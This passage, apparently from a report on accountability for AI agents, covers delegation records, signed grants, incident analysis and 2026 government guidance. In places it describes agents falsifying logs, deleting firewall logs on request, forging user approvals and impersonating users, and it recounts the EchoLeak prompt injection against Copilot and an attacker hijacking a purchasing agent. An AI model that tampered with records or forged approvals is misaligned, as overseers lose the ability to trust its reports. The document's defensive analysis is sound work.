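The poor record would look the same whether the manager's assistant, a colleague's assistant or an intruder had sent the message.

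With the good record, the investigator can see within a minute that the manager approved a message to Alice and that the mail system accepted one to Bob. The manager didn't authorize the message to Bob, and the credential allowed more than the grant did. The investigator would still need the agent's activity log to learn why the agent chose Bob. If the mail system had been able to read the grant before sending, it could have refused the message.

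The purpose in the good record comes from the manager's request. Some designs would also have the agent record its own purpose. This is weaker evidence, since Claude Mythos 5's written account of its surroundings did not reliably predict its actions. It makes sense to keep both statements of purpose and label who wrote each.

The agent also shouldn't be able to falsify the record, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of its examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

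### Identifiers and tokens

A good record requires each agent to have its own identity. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that companies give every agent its own cryptographic keys, list it in a registry, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Other systems should reject any agent or key that isn't in the registry. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions SPIFFE, an existing framework that issues such identities to running programs.

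An agent's name alone doesn't show who authorized an action, because an assistant may work for 50 people in one day. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* therefore recommends binding the agent's identity and permissions to the user or system that operates it. An OAuth token can already name both the user and the agent. A newer specification, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes whoever presents a token prove that they also hold a matching key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Another, Transaction Tokens, carries the details of the original authorization from one service to the next, so the last service in a chain can still identify on whose behalf the first one was acting.

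This works best inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. A shop or a gym may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. NIST reports that work on agent credentials for consumers is at an early stage, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### Signed chains of delegation

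When agents pass work to other agents, digital signatures can show who delegated what. A signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. If the email assistant hands the formatting to a sub-agent, the chain could work like this:

1. The manager signs a grant that lets the assistant read the project files and email Alice until 15:00.
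2. The assistant signs a second grant that lets the formatter read the project files, and attaches the first grant.
3. The formatter requests a file and presents both grants.
4. The file server checks both signatures and both expiry times, and confirms that the second grant is no wider than the first.
5. The server stores both grants with its log entry, so an investigator can follow the request back to the manager.

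The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a related device called a delegation capability token. It builds on Macaroons, a token design that lets each holder add restrictions but not remove any. The server that issues the token has a secret key *K* and uses HMAC, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It calculates *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*), where *id* identifies the token. Adding a restriction *c*₁, such as "read only", gives *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁), and adding *c*₂, such as "only this folder", gives *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). An agent that receives *s*₁ can calculate *s*₂, but it can't recover *s*₀ to remove the first restriction. The server can use *K* to repeat the calculation and check the result.

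Adding restrictions to a token is a neat way to limit what a sub-agent can do, but it is a poor record of who delegated the work. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, and the calculation doesn't show who did. Investigators therefore also need signatures that identify the signers.

### Accountability in the other direction

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that when agents grant permissions down a chain, they also send signed reports back up it. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which gives part of it to agent C. B checks C's work, signs a report on it, and sends A that report with C's own signed statement. A checks B's work directly, but for C's work it checks only that B verified it properly. Each agent is responsible to the one that gave it the task, so if C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under their agreement, and B claims from C.

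A signature proves who made a report, but not that the report is true. B's signature will be valid even if B barely looked at C's work. The paper proposes that a trusted third party certify B's methods of checking, but then somebody has to trust the third party's work too.

In a long chain, the user can't realistically audit an agent five steps away. The paper therefore suggests "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. For example, before the email assistant sends the recording of Tuesday's meeting to an outside translation agent, it would either accept the risk of a leak or ask the manager.

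The first option only means something if a company has agreed to take responsibility for the agent. With that condition, it is a sensible rule, because somebody has to decide who will bear a loss before it happens, and the decision goes on record.

Common protocols didn't support much of this when the paper came out in February 2026. According to the paper, A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, had no standard place for a chain of signatures and accepted a task as complete without further checks. The Model Context Protocol had no policy on deep delegation chains and didn't address liability. Payments were better supported. Under another protocol, AP2, a user signs a "mandate" that authorizes an agent to spend money, which leaves a record the user can't easily disown.

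### What incident analysis requires

Authorization records show what people allowed, but not why an agent did something else. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods from fields such as aviation and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, excessive access and hostile text. "Cognitive errors" include overlooking or misunderstanding information, though the paper uses the term without assuming that agents think like people.

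To tell these causes apart, they say, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs:** all prompts, outside text, written reasoning, actions and outputs, with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the model and its software, recent changes, and settings such as random seeds. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself.
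- **Tool information:** what each tool could do, what the agent did with it, any errors, and how the agent got access to it.

The last item is especially useful for questions about permission. Ezell and colleagues distinguish tools that needed no credentials from those the agent accessed with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials, or an account it created for itself. A log of the agent's actions may not be enough to establish which of these applied. If the agent uses a browser, for instance, the log might not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier session.

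Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such information with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two cases might need different fixes. Telling the cases apart would require the exact text the model had received and its written reasoning, though that reasoning might be misleading.

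Their list covers how the agent got access but not whether the person who gave it access had the right to. The list works best alongside a record of grants and approvals.

Investigators may also need to re-run the model, so developers should keep old versions available after an incident. OpenAI did not do this after the Hugging Face attack.

### What governments ask for

Three sets of official documents in 2026 dealt with these problems, and none of them binds companies by itself.

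CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the Five Eyes guidance on May 1. The guidance covers designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and its advice on records is the most detailed of the three. Besides separate identities and protected logs, it recommends a unified log of exchanges between agents. Under its recommendations, agents could not change their own privileges, and could delegate without approval only if the grant had an expiry time and a recorded chain of delegation. It also advises companies to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

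Singapore released its framework for AI agents on January 22. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework has four steps: assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users act responsibly through transparency and training (Human Resources Online, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*). It also emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable (Smart Cities World, *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI*). The law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

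NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February paper, it mostly asks questions, such as how to make agents log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie those actions back to a human authorization. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; the page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI"). The centre hasn't yet produced a project description, but it eventually plans to publish a practical guide with worked examples. The first project will leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would do little for a gym or shop contacted by a stranger's AI assistant.

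| Document | Who it addresses | What it asks them to do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Give agents separate identities, record grants and protect logs | No |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Limit agents' powers and make people accountable | No |
| NIST's concept paper | Anyone with relevant expertise | Comment on how to identify and authorize agents | No |

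Voluntary guidance can have legal effects, because a court deciding whether a deployer was careless may look at what official bodies recommended at the time. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the Five Eyes guidance will raise compliance expectations and advises companies to build defensible records of how they reduced risk. The EU AI Act's rules on logs will be binding, but they cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet.

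### What companies can show

Companies often think their records are better than they are. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* doesn't state who ran the survey. The only person it quotes works for Illumio, which sells software for limiting which systems can communicate, so Illumio was probably involved in the survey.

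The two figures are compatible, because a company may know which databases its agents can open without knowing what they did there. After an accident, it needs to know what the agents did. About three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work, although the Five Eyes guidance advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

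About a quarter of respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least common choice. If nobody wrote down an agent's permissions, investigators can't tell whether it exceeded them, even with a perfect log of its actions.

The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that they disagreed widely about who is held accountable when an agent causes harm. The most common answer apparently drew only 24%, and 5% said the agent itself. Most (65%) thought someone other than the person now responsible should be. One network administrator said an agent had caused an outage by using an expired credential, and that the cause took a long time to trace because their company's audit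 trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent".

The vendors also disagree. Jason Meller of 1Password thinks whoever authorized the agent's access should answer for how the agent uses it, regardless of who typed the prompts. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks the business leader who approved the agent's use should answer for what it does, and the head of security should be responsible for its limits.

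Both companies sell products that would help with the problems these surveys describe. 1Password is building one that ties each credential to an agent and to the person who authorized it. All the answers are also self-reported. I would trust the admissions of poor records more than the exact percentages, since few security managers have a reason to exaggerate their own failings.

A company can apply Meller's rule simply by looking up a permission grant. But the rule works less well when agents find credentials on their own. Applying it to the PocketOS case would identify either no one or the person who had created the token for another purpose.

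### Privacy and cost

Detailed logs can themselves do harm. An email assistant's activity log contains the manager's correspondence and may include payroll records or medical details that the agent read. An employer could also use the log to watch its staff. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators. They would keep full logs for a limited period, with more time where accidents are more likely or more serious, and extend it if an investigation needs longer. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. It agreed to store nothing for some approved customers, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases.

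*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These could protect privacy in some tasks, but they can't show that a manager meant to approve an email, because they only prove facts about calculations.

A simpler approach is to keep the authorization record longer than the activity log. The authorization record contains much less private information, though it still shows who dealt with whom.

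Authorization records take much less space than records of everything the model saw. Suppose a company has 500 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day. At 2 kilobytes per action, the authorization records come to 1 gigabyte a day. Saving the model's full input before each action, at 400 kilobytes per action, would add 200 gigabytes a day. Much of this text repeats from one action to the next, so storing only the changes would save most of the space. Finding what matters in the text is harder than storing it. The Five Eyes agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and repetitive data make this difficult.

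Stronger checks also take time and computing power. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says they may not be worthwhile for short, low-risk tasks, but warns that safety could become a luxury if only wealthy users can afford verified agents. It recommends mandatory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

### Forged and meaningless approvals

An approval record is only as reliable as the evidence that a person gave the approval. If an agent runs in a manager's own session, it may be able to click "approve" itself, and the log will show that the manager did it. NIST warns that running an agent under a user's local account undermines non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having acted. An agent can also ask the user for a password while it works and then impersonate them. A signature doesn't prove that a person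 approved if the agent can use the signing key. The person has to approve through something the agent can't operate, such as a separate phone.

An outsider can produce misleading records too. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. A record of the grant behind each payment would help, provided the attacker couldn't also create grants.

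Genuine approvals can also mean very little. NIST compares constant permission requests to an attack in which criminals send login notifications until the victim accepts one just to make them stop. As one remedy, NIST mentions a "flight plan", which the user approves once for a whole series of actions. This requires fewer clicks, but a single broad approval can conceal a lot, as Matt Robb's keyboard sale shows.

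Records could help investigators recognise approvals given with little review. If the log records what the screen showed and how long the person looked at it, an investigator can distinguish a manager who spent a minute on one request from one who accepted 200 in an afternoon at two seconds each. The second manager's approvals are better evidence of how the company designed the work than of what the manager wanted. Logging reading times is intrusive, so a company might reasonably do it only for serious actions such as payments and deletions.

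### People named without control

A complete record can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against using people in a chain as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little control over. Nandakumara reports that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect companies to name a person accountable for what their AI does, and argues that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in use. Naming someone in advance prevents later arguments about whose agent it was. But a company could satisfy the rule by naming a junior employee who can't change the agent's access and has never seen its settings.

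To guard against this, the record should include what the named person could do. An owner had real control if they could narrow the agent's access or stop it, and had enough information and time to do so. If the record shows that the owner asked for narrower access in March and a senior manager refused because it would slow the work down, investigators should turn to that manager. Companies have little incentive to keep such records voluntarily, since the records may be used against them, so a binding rule would probably do more than guidance here.
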